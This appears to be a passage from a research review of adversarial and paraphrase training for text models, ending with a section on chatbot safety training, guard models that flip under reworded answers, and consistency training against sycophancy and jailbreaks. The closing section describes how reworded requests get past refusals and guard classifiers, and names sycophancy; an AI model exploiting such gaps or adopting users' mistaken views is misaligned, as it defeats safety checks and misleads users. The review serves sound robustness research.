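Adversarial training on word embeddings never shows the model altered text, so it cannot teach the model where distractors usually appear, and any gain on AddSent must come from transfer.

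Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) tested this with BERT-large in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*. They combined the ordinary method with the variant that needs no labels, and applied the variant to questions with no answer in the passage, from a later version of SQuAD.

F1 rose from 91.4 to 92.4 on ordinary questions, from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent and from 71.1 to 72.5 on the version with one randomly chosen distractor. Yang and colleagues attribute the gains on distractors mainly to the model's higher general accuracy. Training closed about 12% of the gap to a perfect score on ordinary questions but only 6% on AddSent.

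In absolute terms, the model improved more on AddSent than on ordinary questions, so the gap between them narrowed from 30.4 points to 28.9. On either scale, the model was still easy to mislead. A model with explicit access to WordNet had a smaller gap of 23.4 points but was less accurate on ordinary questions.

The embedding noise that Cheng and colleagues found by search improved results more on misleading test sets, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why.

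Adversarial training with embedding perturbations helped more on text with more rare words. On the later version of SQuAD, Yang and colleagues grouped questions by the share of rare words in the question and passage. The training raised F1 by 0.9 points in the group with the fewest rare words and by 2.2 in the group with the most. They suggest that it improves the vectors of words that ordinary training rarely updates. Better vectors could help with paraphrases that use uncommon synonyms, but they did not test such paraphrases.

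### Token edits and inserted text

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares many combinations of training and attack on three kinds of model that score text. Retrievers find passages relevant to a query, rerankers sort those passages, and reward models rate a chatbot's responses. An attack edits a bad text until it outscores a good one, or inserts irrelevant content that should not raise the score.

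Three of the attacks edit the existing text. One makes rudimentary edits by inserting, deleting or swapping letters and words, HotFlip uses the model's gradients to pick replacement tokens, and the third takes replacements from a masked language model. Each of these could make up to 512 edits and usually succeeded, so the number of edits it needed is more informative than its success rate. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score goes up at all.

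The table gives results for the reranker. The first three columns show the average number of edits needed (higher is better), and the last shows how often an inserted sentence raised the score (lower is better).

| Training | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip | Masked language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 | 21.1% |
| Rudimentary edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% |
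| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% |
| Embedding perturbation | 168 | 76.2 | 90.9 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52.4 | 82.5 | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55.4 | 87.5 | 21.1% |
| All except paraphrases | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% |

Training on one kind of token edit helped against the others. For example, HotFlip training raised the number of rudimentary edits needed from 122 to 202. HotFlip training did not help against inserted sentences, and training on inserted text slightly weakened the reranker against edits. Defenses carried over more between edits and insertions in reward models, where training on inserted text raised the number of HotFlip edits needed from 93.8 to 142, more than embedding perturbation did.

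Paraphrase training used a consistency loss that penalised different scores for a text and its paraphrase. It did not protect the reranker against edits and protected the reward model only a little, raising the number of rudimentary edits needed from 97.9 to 128. Tamber and colleagues therefore left it out of their combined method. But none of their attacks rewords a text while keeping its meaning, so the experiment does not show whether the loss achieved its aim of making scores more stable across paraphrases.

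*reWordBench* (2025) reports a better result for a similar loss. Its reward models were trained only on paraphrases but became more robust to other transformations of their inputs. On one of these, the drop in accuracy shrank steadily as the weight of the consistency term increased. The results may differ because *reWordBench* applied transformations designed in advance, while Tamber and colleagues used an attack that searched through hundreds of edits for any remaining weakness.

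The combined method did well partly because its training included three of the four attacks in the table. No training method used the fourth, which relies on a masked language model. Against this attack, the combined method did best for retrievers and reward models and about as well as rudimentary edits for rerankers, but the attack still succeeded against more than 90% of the texts.

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) proposes a general procedure for this kind of comparison, which is to leave out one attack at a time, train on all the others and test on the one left out. It found that training on several attacks could protect a model better against an unseen attack than training on one, perhaps because the unseen attack shares patterns with some of those used in training.

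Patterns shared between the training and test attacks seem to matter a great deal. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) kept some attacks out of the training of SMS spam filters and compared the results by attack family. Protection carried over almost completely to unseen attacks of the same kind. It was much weaker against homoglyphs, which replace a letter with a character that looks the same but has a different code. Learning to tolerate typing errors gives a filter no basis for recognising a character it has never seen. These attacks change spelling and encoding, and are not paraphrases.

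### Paraphrases from other generators

Evidence on actual paraphrases is more encouraging, although the unseen generators usually resemble the ones used in training. In the Hallucination-R1 experiment, Yu and colleagues found similar gains on paraphrases from the training generator and from three others. On a separate dataset, they scored how much each generator's paraphrases varied. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.88 and 0.89, close to Hallucination-R1's 0.93, but Qwen3-8B scored only 0.48 because it tends to produce near-copies.

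On questions from the training dataset, robust accuracy rose least with the near-copies, but the gain was still 8.3 points, so the fine-tuned model had not just adapted to one generator's style. Because the control is missing, it is still unclear how much of the gain came from the rewordings.

Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) studied Bangla sentiment classification in *destroR*, training five pretrained models on successful attacks. One version used paraphrases, another used back-translations through English, and a third used every attack in the study. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded, averaged over the five models and four datasets.

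| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Ahmed and colleagues state that training on one attack also lowered the success of the others. This cannot be checked against their table, which includes only adversarially trained models. Matching tests of the undefended models were still under way. The table does show that training on back-translations protected slightly better against paraphrases than training on paraphrases did. Both generators are built on the same Bangla language model, so this may be transfer between similar sources. It may also be chance, since each result comes from one random seed.

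In an earlier test in the same paper, the paraphrase attack succeeded about 13% of the time against one undefended classifier, compared with 16% against the comparable models after adversarial training. The classifiers and data differ, so training may still have helped, but the comparison hardly suggests a large reduction in successful attacks. The choice of pretrained model mattered far more than the choice of training attacks. BAE succeeded against 40% of texts with the most robust model and 64% with the least robust.

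Robustness seems to transfer more easily to a stronger version of the generator used in training. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that loses much of its accuracy when the text is paraphrased. Training on text paraphrased once kept the detector accurate on text paraphrased twice, and training on the double paraphrases added very little.

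The number of phrasings in training also affects how well a model handles new ones. *In-Context VLA* (2026) studied robots that receive written descriptions of a scene, and varied the wording of each description in training using between 1 and 48 templates. Success with the original instructions was near its maximum after very few templates, while success with paraphrased instructions kept rising until about 24 and then levelled off. A developer who tested only on the original instructions would therefore have used far too few templates.

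### Gains on seen and unseen rewrites

The table below compares gains within each study. A positive number means that F1, accuracy or success rate rose, or that attack success or the share of broken examples fell. Gains are in percentage points, except in the reading comprehension rows, which use F1 points. The measures differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row. Only the robot study compares its model with a control given the same amount of extra training on the original inputs.

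No row in the table tests rewordings written by people. The closest evidence is Gan and Ng's set of 56 hand-written questions, which is too small to show whether the gains carry over to human rewordings. On machine-made rewrites, the gains carried over best when the unseen rewrites were produced in much the same way as those used in training, or when the training data left no easy cue for the model to exploit.

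| Study | Training rewrites | Unseen test rewrites | Gain on seen | Gain on unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang, 2017 | AddSent | AddSentMod | +35.6 | +4.9 |
| Wang and Bansal | AddSent | AddSentMod | +37.1 | +4.9 |
| Wang and Bansal | Distractors in mid-passage | Distractors first or last | Not reported | +32 to +33 |
| Chen and Tanrikulu, random selection | Distractor last | Sentences shuffled | +10.3 | +4.9 |
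| Yang and colleagues, 2019 | Embedding perturbations | AddSent | Not reported | +2.5 |
| Einolghozati and colleagues | Spanish back-translations | Czech back-translations, autoencoder | +20.1 | +4.7 to +7.6 |
| Huang and Chang | SynPG paraphrases | SCPN paraphrases | Not reported | +7 to +24 |
| Ivgi and Berant, IMDB | BFF, online | Genetic search over the same synonyms | +29.1 | +27.8 |
| Yoo and Qi, IMDB | A2T | Four other attacks | +30.2 | +14 to +27 |
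| Yoo and Qi, SNLI | A2T | Four other attacks | +37.7 | +1 to +5 |
| Tamber and colleagues, reranker | HotFlip edits | Inserted sentences | +9.6 | −0.7 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Bangla paraphrases | Back-translation, TextFooler, BAE | No baseline | No baseline |
| Yu and colleagues, SimpleQuestions | Hallucination-R1 paraphrases | Paraphrases from three other models | +10.9 | +8.3 to +12.6 |
| Li and colleagues, robots | Paraphrased instructions | Polite and wordy paraphrases | +32.8 | +27.2 |

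## Why gains can fail to transfer, and what too much invariance costs

Paraphrase training can fail to help with new rewordings for at least four reasons. The paraphrase generator may cover only some of the ways people reword a sentence, and the model may learn patterns specific to the generator's output. Some paraphrases may have wrong labels, or the model may lack an internal representation in which a sentence and its paraphrase are alike. Training on a wider range of paraphrases is the obvious remedy, but a model trained to ignore differences in wording can begin to ignore differences in meaning.

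### Telling the explanations apart

If coverage is the problem, training on more kinds of rewriting should help even with kinds that are still missing. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* found some evidence of this by training on several attacks and testing on one left out of training. Paraphrases further from familiar wording also seem to be harder. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DuReader_robust*, tested three Chinese reading comprehension models on paraphrased search questions. The more words a paraphrase changed, the more often it changed the answer. These models had no paraphrase training, however, so the result doesn't show whether training on the harder rewordings would help.

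A model that has learned patterns specific to the generator should lose much of its gain when only an incidental feature changes. This happened when Jia and Liang moved their distractor sentence and changed the fake answers. Einolghozati and colleagues' results suggest the same for paraphrases. Training on one system's Czech back-translations helped about twice as much on that system's output as on output from another Czech system.

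The 2019 survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* describes overfitting to the training attack as confirmed for images but says "it remains to be demonstrated in texts". Jia and Liang had come close to demonstrating it in text two years earlier, though with added sentences rather than paraphrases. Few other experiments could have detected the problem because, as Yoo and Qi point out, most studies of adversarial training on text tested only the attack used in training.

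Wrong labels in the training data should lower accuracy on every test, including tests on new paraphrases from the training generator. They can therefore explain a small gain more easily than one that disappears when the test paraphrases come from a different generator. The exception is when the test paraphrases also inherit their labels automatically. The model then scores higher by repeating the generator's mistakes, and that gain disappears on a test with correct labels. The harm from wrong labels can be large. In AutoQA, unfiltered paraphrases lowered a parser's accuracy by about ten points.

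Even training on the right kind of example should fail if the model lacks the right representation. Liu and colleagues saw this with misspelled words, which their models barely learned to handle. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) found a case where changing the representation was enough. Their dialogue model treated "cake" and "cakes" as unrelated vocabulary items, and grammatical errors in its input lowered one of its F1 scores from 3.52 to 3.09. When they split words into smaller pieces, so that related forms shared a piece, the score was 3.66 without errors and 3.54 with them, even though the model had never trained on such errors.

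Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning test can distinguish a model that lacks a needed representation from one whose training data had a gap, but it cannot distinguish poor coverage from learned habits. It is also uninformative when nearly all the new examples have the same label. One set of antonym examples contained only contradictions, so a model could get every example right by always answering "contradiction".

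The evidence suggests that poor coverage or learned habits explain most failures to transfer better than a missing representation does. But few experiments changed one factor at a time, and the same model may fail for more than one reason.

### Labels on a graph of phrasings

Xie and colleagues formalise the coverage explanation in their analysis of UDA. They treat each text as a node in a graph, with an edge between two texts if the generator can turn one into the other. A component is a set of texts connected by chains of edges. The consistency loss trains the model to give the same output for texts joined by an edge, so a label on one text can spread throughout its component but not beyond it.

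Suppose a generator can only replace one word with another. It might connect "What was happening to subscriber numbers?" to "What was happening to subscriber figures?", but it could never connect either to "What was going on with subscriber numbers?", which has an extra word. That question belongs to a different component and needs its own labelled example.

The analysis makes three assumptions:

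- Every rewrite is a text that could occur in the unlabelled data.
- Every rewrite keeps the original's correct label.
- If the generator can turn x into x′, it can also turn x′ into x.

Let Pᵢ be the probability that a labelled example falls in component i. A new text, drawn from the same source, falls in that component with probability Pᵢ. The chance that none of m labelled examples does is (1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ. The probability that no label reaches the new text is therefore

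Pr = Σᵢ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ.

With two components of 0.7 and 0.3 and two labelled examples, this gives

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

The smaller component holds 30% of the texts but accounts for 70% of the failures. A weaker generator that split the larger component into two parts, with 40% and 30% of all texts, would raise the probability of failure to about 44%.

Plain augmentation passes a label only from a labelled text to its direct neighbours, but a consistency loss on unlabelled text can pass it along a chain of neighbours. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of 15 texts, four of them labelled. With a simple generator, augmentation determines the labels of 7 texts and UDA, their consistency method, determines 10. With a better generator, augmentation determines 9 and UDA all 15.

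The theorem assumes that users write the way the labelled data is written. If component i makes up a share Qᵢ of users' texts, the same reasoning gives a failure probability of Σᵢ Qᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ. When 20% of users' phrasings lie in components with no labelled data, this probability is at least 0.2, however many labels the other components have. More paraphrases of the same kind don't help, because they add no edge to the unlabelled components.

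Xie and colleagues also show that a number of labels proportional to k/ε, where k is the number of components, keeps the probability of failure to the order of ε. Their proof takes equal components as the worst case, which is wrong when labels are plentiful. With ten labels, two equal components give a failure probability of 0.1%, but components of 0.9 and 0.1 give 3.5%. The result still holds because, with m labels, each component adds at most 1/(2.718m) to the failure probability, so the total is at most k/(2.718m). For paraphrases, the correction means that rare phrasings cause most of the failures once common ones have labels.

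The assumption that connected sentences share a label is the hardest to satisfy. A single edge between "the acting was good" and "the acting was not good" joins a positive component to a negative one, and labels then spread in both directions. A translation system that samples its words gives almost every sentence some tiny probability. If every possible rewrite counted as an edge, nearly all sentences would be connected, so the graph makes sense only if it leaves out very unlikely rewrites. Raising the sampling temperature adds both useful and wrong connections.

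### How networks generalise between components

In the graph model, a text in a component without labels always counts as an error. A real network can often classify such a text correctly, because the text shares words with labelled texts or because the network learned in pretraining that two phrases are similar. The effect is large in UDA's results on film reviews, where a transformer with random initial weights made about five times as many errors as BERT-large, although the graph was the same for both.

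*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives an artificial example in which the graph doesn't help. The example uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to two versions of one input and dissimilar vectors to different inputs. Each input was a list of +1s and −1s, and only the first few numbers determined the label. The augmentation shrank the other numbers by a random factor but kept their signs. The original could therefore be recovered from any altered version, so no two inputs shared a version and the graph connected none of them.

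The graph argument would require a label for every input, but a simple classifier got 99.5% of the labels right using vectors learned by a linear network. With vectors from a two-layer network, it got only 74.1% right, or 89.5% when training included a penalty on large weights, although both two-layer versions had a lower contrastive loss than the linear network. Saunshi and colleagues also constructed vectors that had an even lower loss but gave a classifier no better accuracy than random guessing.

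The example shows that two networks can do equally well on the training paraphrases and very differently on new inputs, although it uses contrastive learning rather than UDA, and lists of signs are far simpler than sentences. A poor result on unseen rewordings may therefore be due to the network or the training algorithm as much as the generator.

### Why similar sentences can need different answers

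Training only on correct paraphrases can also lead to over-stability, where a model keeps the same answer when the meaning has changed. By most simple measures of distance, "the film was good" is closer to "the film was not good", which differs by one word, than to "I enjoyed watching it", which shares no words with it but means nearly the same.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) say that a distance measure fits a task only if, for any input x, every input with the same correct label is closer to x than any input with a different label. Suppose a same-label input lies at distance 3 from x and a different-label input at distance 1. A model that keeps its answer everywhere within distance 3 is wrong on the closer input, and one that is free to change its answer beyond distance 1 may be wrong on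 the farther one. A distance measure that fitted perfectly would be hard to find, because anyone who had one could solve the task by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

Paraphrase training requires the same answer only on the paraphrases it uses, not throughout such a region. But a network can meet that requirement by becoming less sensitive in general. Suppose a synonym moves a word's vector a short way in some direction and changes the model's score by 0.5, while an antonym moves it three times as far in the same direction and changes the score by 1.5. If training halves the model's sensitivity to that direction, the changes become 0.25 and 0.75. If the answer flips when the score changes by 1, the antonym would have flipped it before training but would no longer do so.

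Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off on images of handwritten digits. They altered digits just enough to change what people saw, for example by turning a 3 into a 5 with 20 changed pixels. One model had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy when each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 automatically altered images within that limit, the model gave the original label for 96%, but it matched the labels people gave the altered images for 63%. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people for 12%.

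Less extreme defences had the same fault. On images where changing a few pixels had changed people's answers, an undefended model agreed with people 80% of the time, while five defended models did so 27% to 58% of the time. Adversarial training against larger changes reduced agreement. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training increased agreement, but models trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

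An ordinary test set would not reveal any of this, because it contains few near-identical images with different labels. Text datasets have the same gap. For example, a collection of film reviews seldom includes both a review and its exact negation, so a sentiment classifier can become less sensitive to "not" without losing much clean accuracy.

### Dialogue systems that ignore negation

Niu and Bansal tested for both faults in systems that answer technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. They made some changes that should not affect the reply, such as paraphrasing the user's message, and others that should, such as adding "not" to a verb or replacing a word with its antonym. The table shows one system's F1 scores, which measure how well the technical verbs in its replies matched those in human replies to the original messages. For negations and antonyms, a lower score is better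 because the original reply should no longer fit.

| Change to the message | Before training on the change | After training on the change | Original messages, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | – | – |
| Paraphrase from a neural network | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
| Negation | 6.06 | 5.01 | 6.07 |
| Antonym | 5.85 | 5.43 | 5.98 |

Before the extra training, paraphrases lowered the score and negations did not, so the system was both too sensitive to wording and not sensitive enough to meaning.

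For negations and antonyms, Niu and Bansal added a max-margin loss:

max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s)),

where t is the human reply, s the original message and a the altered one. The loss is zero once the reply is sufficiently less probable after the altered message. With their margin of M = 0.1, "sufficiently" means about 10% less probable, which is a modest demand.

The drop in F1 shows that the system's replies to altered messages changed, but not that they became appropriate, since a meaningless reply would also lower the score. When people compared replies to ordinary messages, they preferred the antonym-trained system to the original by 40% to 31%, but preferred the original to the negation-trained one by 41% to 34%. Niu and Bansal trained a separate model for each change, so their results do not show whether paraphrase training made the system more likely to ignore a negation.

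A second task shows how over-stability can look like robustness. Two programs each had a private list of entries and exchanged messages and guesses to find the one entry they shared. None of the paraphrases or other harmless changes affected them. But when Niu and Bansal replaced every word in the messages except entity names with random words, the programs still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 94% with normal messages. They were robust to paraphrases because they used only the names in the messages.

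### Synonym training makes antonyms harder to notice

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested the trade-off directly in text, using MNLI, an entailment dataset, and QQP, a set of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not. Their antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer. For instance, BERT correctly classified "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" as duplicates. When "difference" in the first question was changed to "sameness", BERT's probability for "duplicate" rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

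They compared ordinary training with A2T and with SAFER's random word substitutions. They also introduced balanced adversarial training, which uses both synonyms and antonyms. Each table cell gives the success rate of the antonym attack, then that of the synonym attack (lower is better for both).

| Training | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI | BERT, QQP | RoBERTa, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5% / 36.6% | 55.9% / 30.9% | 44.9% / 21.2% | 40.5% / 18.9% |
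| A2T | 56.5% / 21.7% | 56.8% / 19.8% | 36.3% / 14.7% | 42.4% / 13.0% |
| SAFER | 63.3% / 10.6% | 67.2% / 10.0% | 50.1% / 4.8% | 46.1% / 4.9% |
| Balanced, pairs | 35.5% / 26.7% | 38.7% / 27.3% | 22.5% / 16.0% | 15.3% / 16.6% |
| Balanced, triplets | 34.3% / 25.7% | 33.0% / 27.5% | 16.2% / 15.7% | 13.0% / 16.9% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym substitutions but made every model more vulnerable to antonym substitutions, by 5 to 11 points. Smaller training batches strengthened both effects. Clean accuracy hardly changed on QQP and fell by at most 1.6 points on MNLI, so it was a poor indicator of the problem.

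A2T did not show the same over-stability. It reduced the success of synonym attacks in all four cases, while antonym attacks became slightly more successful in two cases and less successful in the other two. Either its gains against synonym attacks were too small to cause over-stability, or its choice of training rewrites helped prevent it. Chen and colleagues took SAFER's synonyms from the nearest neighbours in general word vectors, where antonyms can also be close together. Some of SAFER's over-stability may therefore come from training on substitutions that changed the meaning.

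As SAFER training made synonym attacks less successful, the success rate of attacks that added or removed a "not" rose on QQP but did not change significantly on MNLI. A model can evidently become over-stable to one kind of change in meaning without becoming over-stable to all of them.

### Training on both kinds of change

Balanced adversarial training adds a contrastive loss to the usual supervised loss. For each input x, it creates one version x₊ with synonyms and one version x₋ with an antonym. The triplet form of the loss is

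max(0, d(x, x₊) + m − d(x, x₋)),

where d is the distance between the model's vectors for two inputs. The loss pulls the synonym version closer and pushes the antonym version away until the second distance exceeds the first by the margin m. The pairs form sets a separate penalty for each distance.

Training with triplets cut the success rate of antonym attacks by 23 to 29 points compared with ordinary training, and clean accuracy stayed within a point. It also made synonym attacks less successful, but that improvement was only one-seventh to two-fifths as large as SAFER's. A developer choosing between the two methods would have to decide whether errors on antonyms or synonyms matter more.

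The training and test antonyms both came from WordNet, and the attack always replaced a single word, so the models may have learned to spot WordNet's antonyms without becoming better at noticing other changes in meaning. Chen and colleagues also assumed that swapping in an antonym changes the correct label, which is usually but not always true.

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, tested a similar remedy on names not used in training. Their BERT model could answer a question about a passage or reply that the passage had no answer. For a question about what Fort Caroline was renamed after a Spanish attack, it gave the answer "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability of "San Mateo" rose to 99%.

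Their attack searches for such replacements and succeeds if one raises the model's confidence in its original answer. Of 100 successful attacks checked, 84 produced well-formed questions that had a different answer or none. Welbl and colleagues then trained the model to reply "no answer" to altered questions, which they drew at random or found with the attack. The last two columns of the table show F1 on ordinary questions from SQuAD 2.0.

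| Training | Attack success, names used in training | Attack success, new names | F1, answerable questions | F1, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 51.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| Random altered questions | 18.9% | 20.7% | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| Altered questions found by search | 28.3% | 23.8% | 76.4 | 77.1 |

Nearly all the improvement carried over to new names. Random alterations worked better than those found by search, which Welbl and colleagues say may be a sign of overfitting to the attack. The random alterations also made the model more likely to reply "no answer". It did better on unanswerable questions but lost almost five points on answerable ones, so the overall F1 stayed at 76.5 and hid the change.

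Training on random alterations also raised F1 on Jia and Liang's AddSent from 66.0 to 70.3, although the training never added a distractor to a passage. This suggests the model had learned to compare more of the question with the passage. In another experiment, Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT on passages that each contained only one number, then tested it on passages with several. Adding altered questions to the training data raised F1 from 48.0 to 58.9. They did not test whether the models became more likely to change their answers when a question was harmlessly paraphrased.

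Training on altered examples can lower accuracy on the original task. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples from the task of judging whether a statement follows from a table of facts. Accuracy improved on the altered examples but fell on the original test sets.

In a 2026 robot study, Li and colleagues found little over-stability after paraphrase training. But they tested this with instructions for a different task, which are much easier to tell apart from the original instruction than the same instruction with "not" added.

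## Whether safety training of language models repeats the pattern

Developers teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests partly by fine-tuning them on examples. A reworded request may differ from those examples, as unseen paraphrases differed from the training data of earlier classifiers, and chatbots have failed to refuse reworded requests. If safety training follows the same pattern as paraphrase training, adding rewordings to the safety data will protect a model mostly against similar rewordings.

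*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes one such training set, which pairs each harmful request with a refusal drawn at random from 20 stock sentences, such as "I can't assist with that", and includes two harmless requests for every harmful one. The 20 sentences keep the model from overfitting to a single form of refusal, but they don't add variety to the requests, which is what the prediction concerns.

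Several papers connect safety training to the earlier work on paraphrases. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) cites the TextFooler attack on BERT as part of the evidence that safety classifiers rely on surface cues. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) traces its method back to UDA. *CHASE* (2026) objects that adversarial training for chatbots usually trains and tests on the same family of attacks, as Yoo and Qi had said of text classifiers. These papers describe shared faults and methods, so whether safety training repeats the pattern depends on how well the defences work against new rewordings.

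### Guard models and reworded answers

The closest counterpart to the older classifiers is a guard model, which reads a chatbot's answer and estimates the probability that it is safe. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, it would pass the first refusal and block the second.

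Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models from three families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from a dataset on hate speech, paraphrased its answers and discarded paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. An answer counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase crossed the threshold.

Fewer than 1% of answers flipped when a guard had scored them at 0.75 or above, but between 36% and 75% flipped when it had scored them at 0.25 or below. The second kind of flip is more dangerous, because the guard then passes an answer it had confidently classified as unsafe. Some of the rates for these low-scoring answers are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that there were few of them.

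A set of human-written refusals produced rare but extreme failures. LLaMA Guard 8B gave "Due to policy restrictions, I'm unable to answer that." an average score of 0.98, but for at least one user prompt it scored this sentence 0.97 lower than a standard refusal.

Some of the machine-made paraphrases changed the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted were true paraphrases. Accepting only the pairs Qwen was almost certain about raised this to 92%, but missed over 93% of the true paraphrases. One listed paraphrase turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows some people in, so a guard model may be right to score the two differently.

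### A training target without labels

Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned each guard model to give all n paraphrases of an answer the same score. With pᵢ as the score of paraphrase i and p̂ as a target for the whole set, the loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|.

The target comes from the guard's own scores, so the method needs no human labels. A few high scores can pull up the average, which is the obvious choice for p̂. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.98 and 0.99. The average is 0.504, so training would push all five scores to just above the "safe" threshold, although the guard rated three of the paraphrases unsafe.

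The method instead chooses the target in three steps:

1. It converts each score to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
2. It measures how lopsided these values are from their quartiles, as (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).
3. It takes the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score unusually high, the 75th if a few score unusually low, and a point slightly below the middle, such as the 40th, if the scores are roughly symmetric.

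In the example the measure is 0.68, which indicates a tail of high scores, so the target is 0.15. The rule is cautious only when the outlying scores are high. If one paraphrase exposes a danger that the guard misses in the others, the rule treats that paraphrase's low score as an outlier and raises it.

Averaging pushed scores upwards in the experiments. It produced fewer flips among ambiguous answers than the three-step rule, but some models no longer rated anything as confidently unsafe, which is a partial collapse to a constant answer. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, the larger models' accuracy fell by a relative 0.7% with averaging and 0.6% with the median, and rose by 2.7% with the three-step rule.

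### Results on unseen styles

Pinneri and Louizos tested transfer with paraphrases in four styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate. The flip rates below are averages over three groups of answers (confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe), weighted equally. The averages for unseen styles were calculated for this report from the paper's figures for each group, using the paper's averaging method.

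| Guard model | Flips, ordinary paraphrases | Flips, unseen styles | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 49.7% → 40.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 63.1% → 42.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 35.9% → 38.5% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 54.9% → 41.8% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 45.5% → 26.0% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
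| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 52.3% → 30.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

Training cut the flip rate by an average of 58% on ordinary paraphrases and 25% on unseen styles. This resembles the older results, where training also helped with unfamiliar rewordings, but much less than with familiar ones. Among the larger models, Granite Guardian 8B improved most on ordinary paraphrases but got worse on the unseen styles.

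Of the 18 flip rates for unseen styles, 14 fell and four rose. Three of the four increases were among confidently safe answers, where a flip means the guard blocks something harmless. The flip rate for confidently unsafe answers fell for all six models. Training changes which answers are in each group, so the rates before and after do not cover exactly the same answers.

Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that the unseen styles may still share traces of the process that produced the training paraphrases, and they call for tests on human-written variants. The accuracy results also call for caution, because ShieldGemma 2B became the steadiest model on ordinary paraphrases but still labelled fewer than half of the benchmark's answers correctly.

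The training also made the LLaMA Guard models' scores better estimates of how often they were right, but made Granite Guardian's worse. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by a positive constant, also improved these estimates for some models. It cannot move a score across 0.5, so it changed no answer's label. The flip rate in ShieldGemma's ambiguous group dropped from 50% to 3% only because the scaling moved answers between the groups.

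### Matching outputs and matching activations

Irpan and colleagues applied consistency training to chatbots, which write whole responses, to reduce sycophancy and jailbreaks. In sycophancy, the model adopts a user's mistaken opinion, and in a jailbreak, it complies with a harmful request that someone has altered to get past its refusal. For both faults, they paired a clean prompt with a wrapped version that adds the misleading text, and trained the model to treat the wrapped prompt like the clean one.

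Their output-level method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), came from earlier work on sycophancy. The model first answers the clean prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer, word for word, to the wrapped prompt. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of refusals uses the same training step, but experts or an older model wrote the answers.

Activation consistency training (ACT) uses no response text. It trains the model's hidden vectors for the wrapped prompt to match, at every layer, the original model's vectors for the clean prompt. The loss covers only the words that both prompts share at the end. Training on every position made the model unstable.

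BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well. BCT raised the share of cases in which Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 67.8% to 79.5%, and ACT raised it to 80.1%. Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the older and much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its accuracy on general knowledge questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT.

Each cell in the table of jailbreak results gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, then the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. The older refusals came from the previous generation of each model.

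| Model | Before | Older refusals | BCT | ACT |
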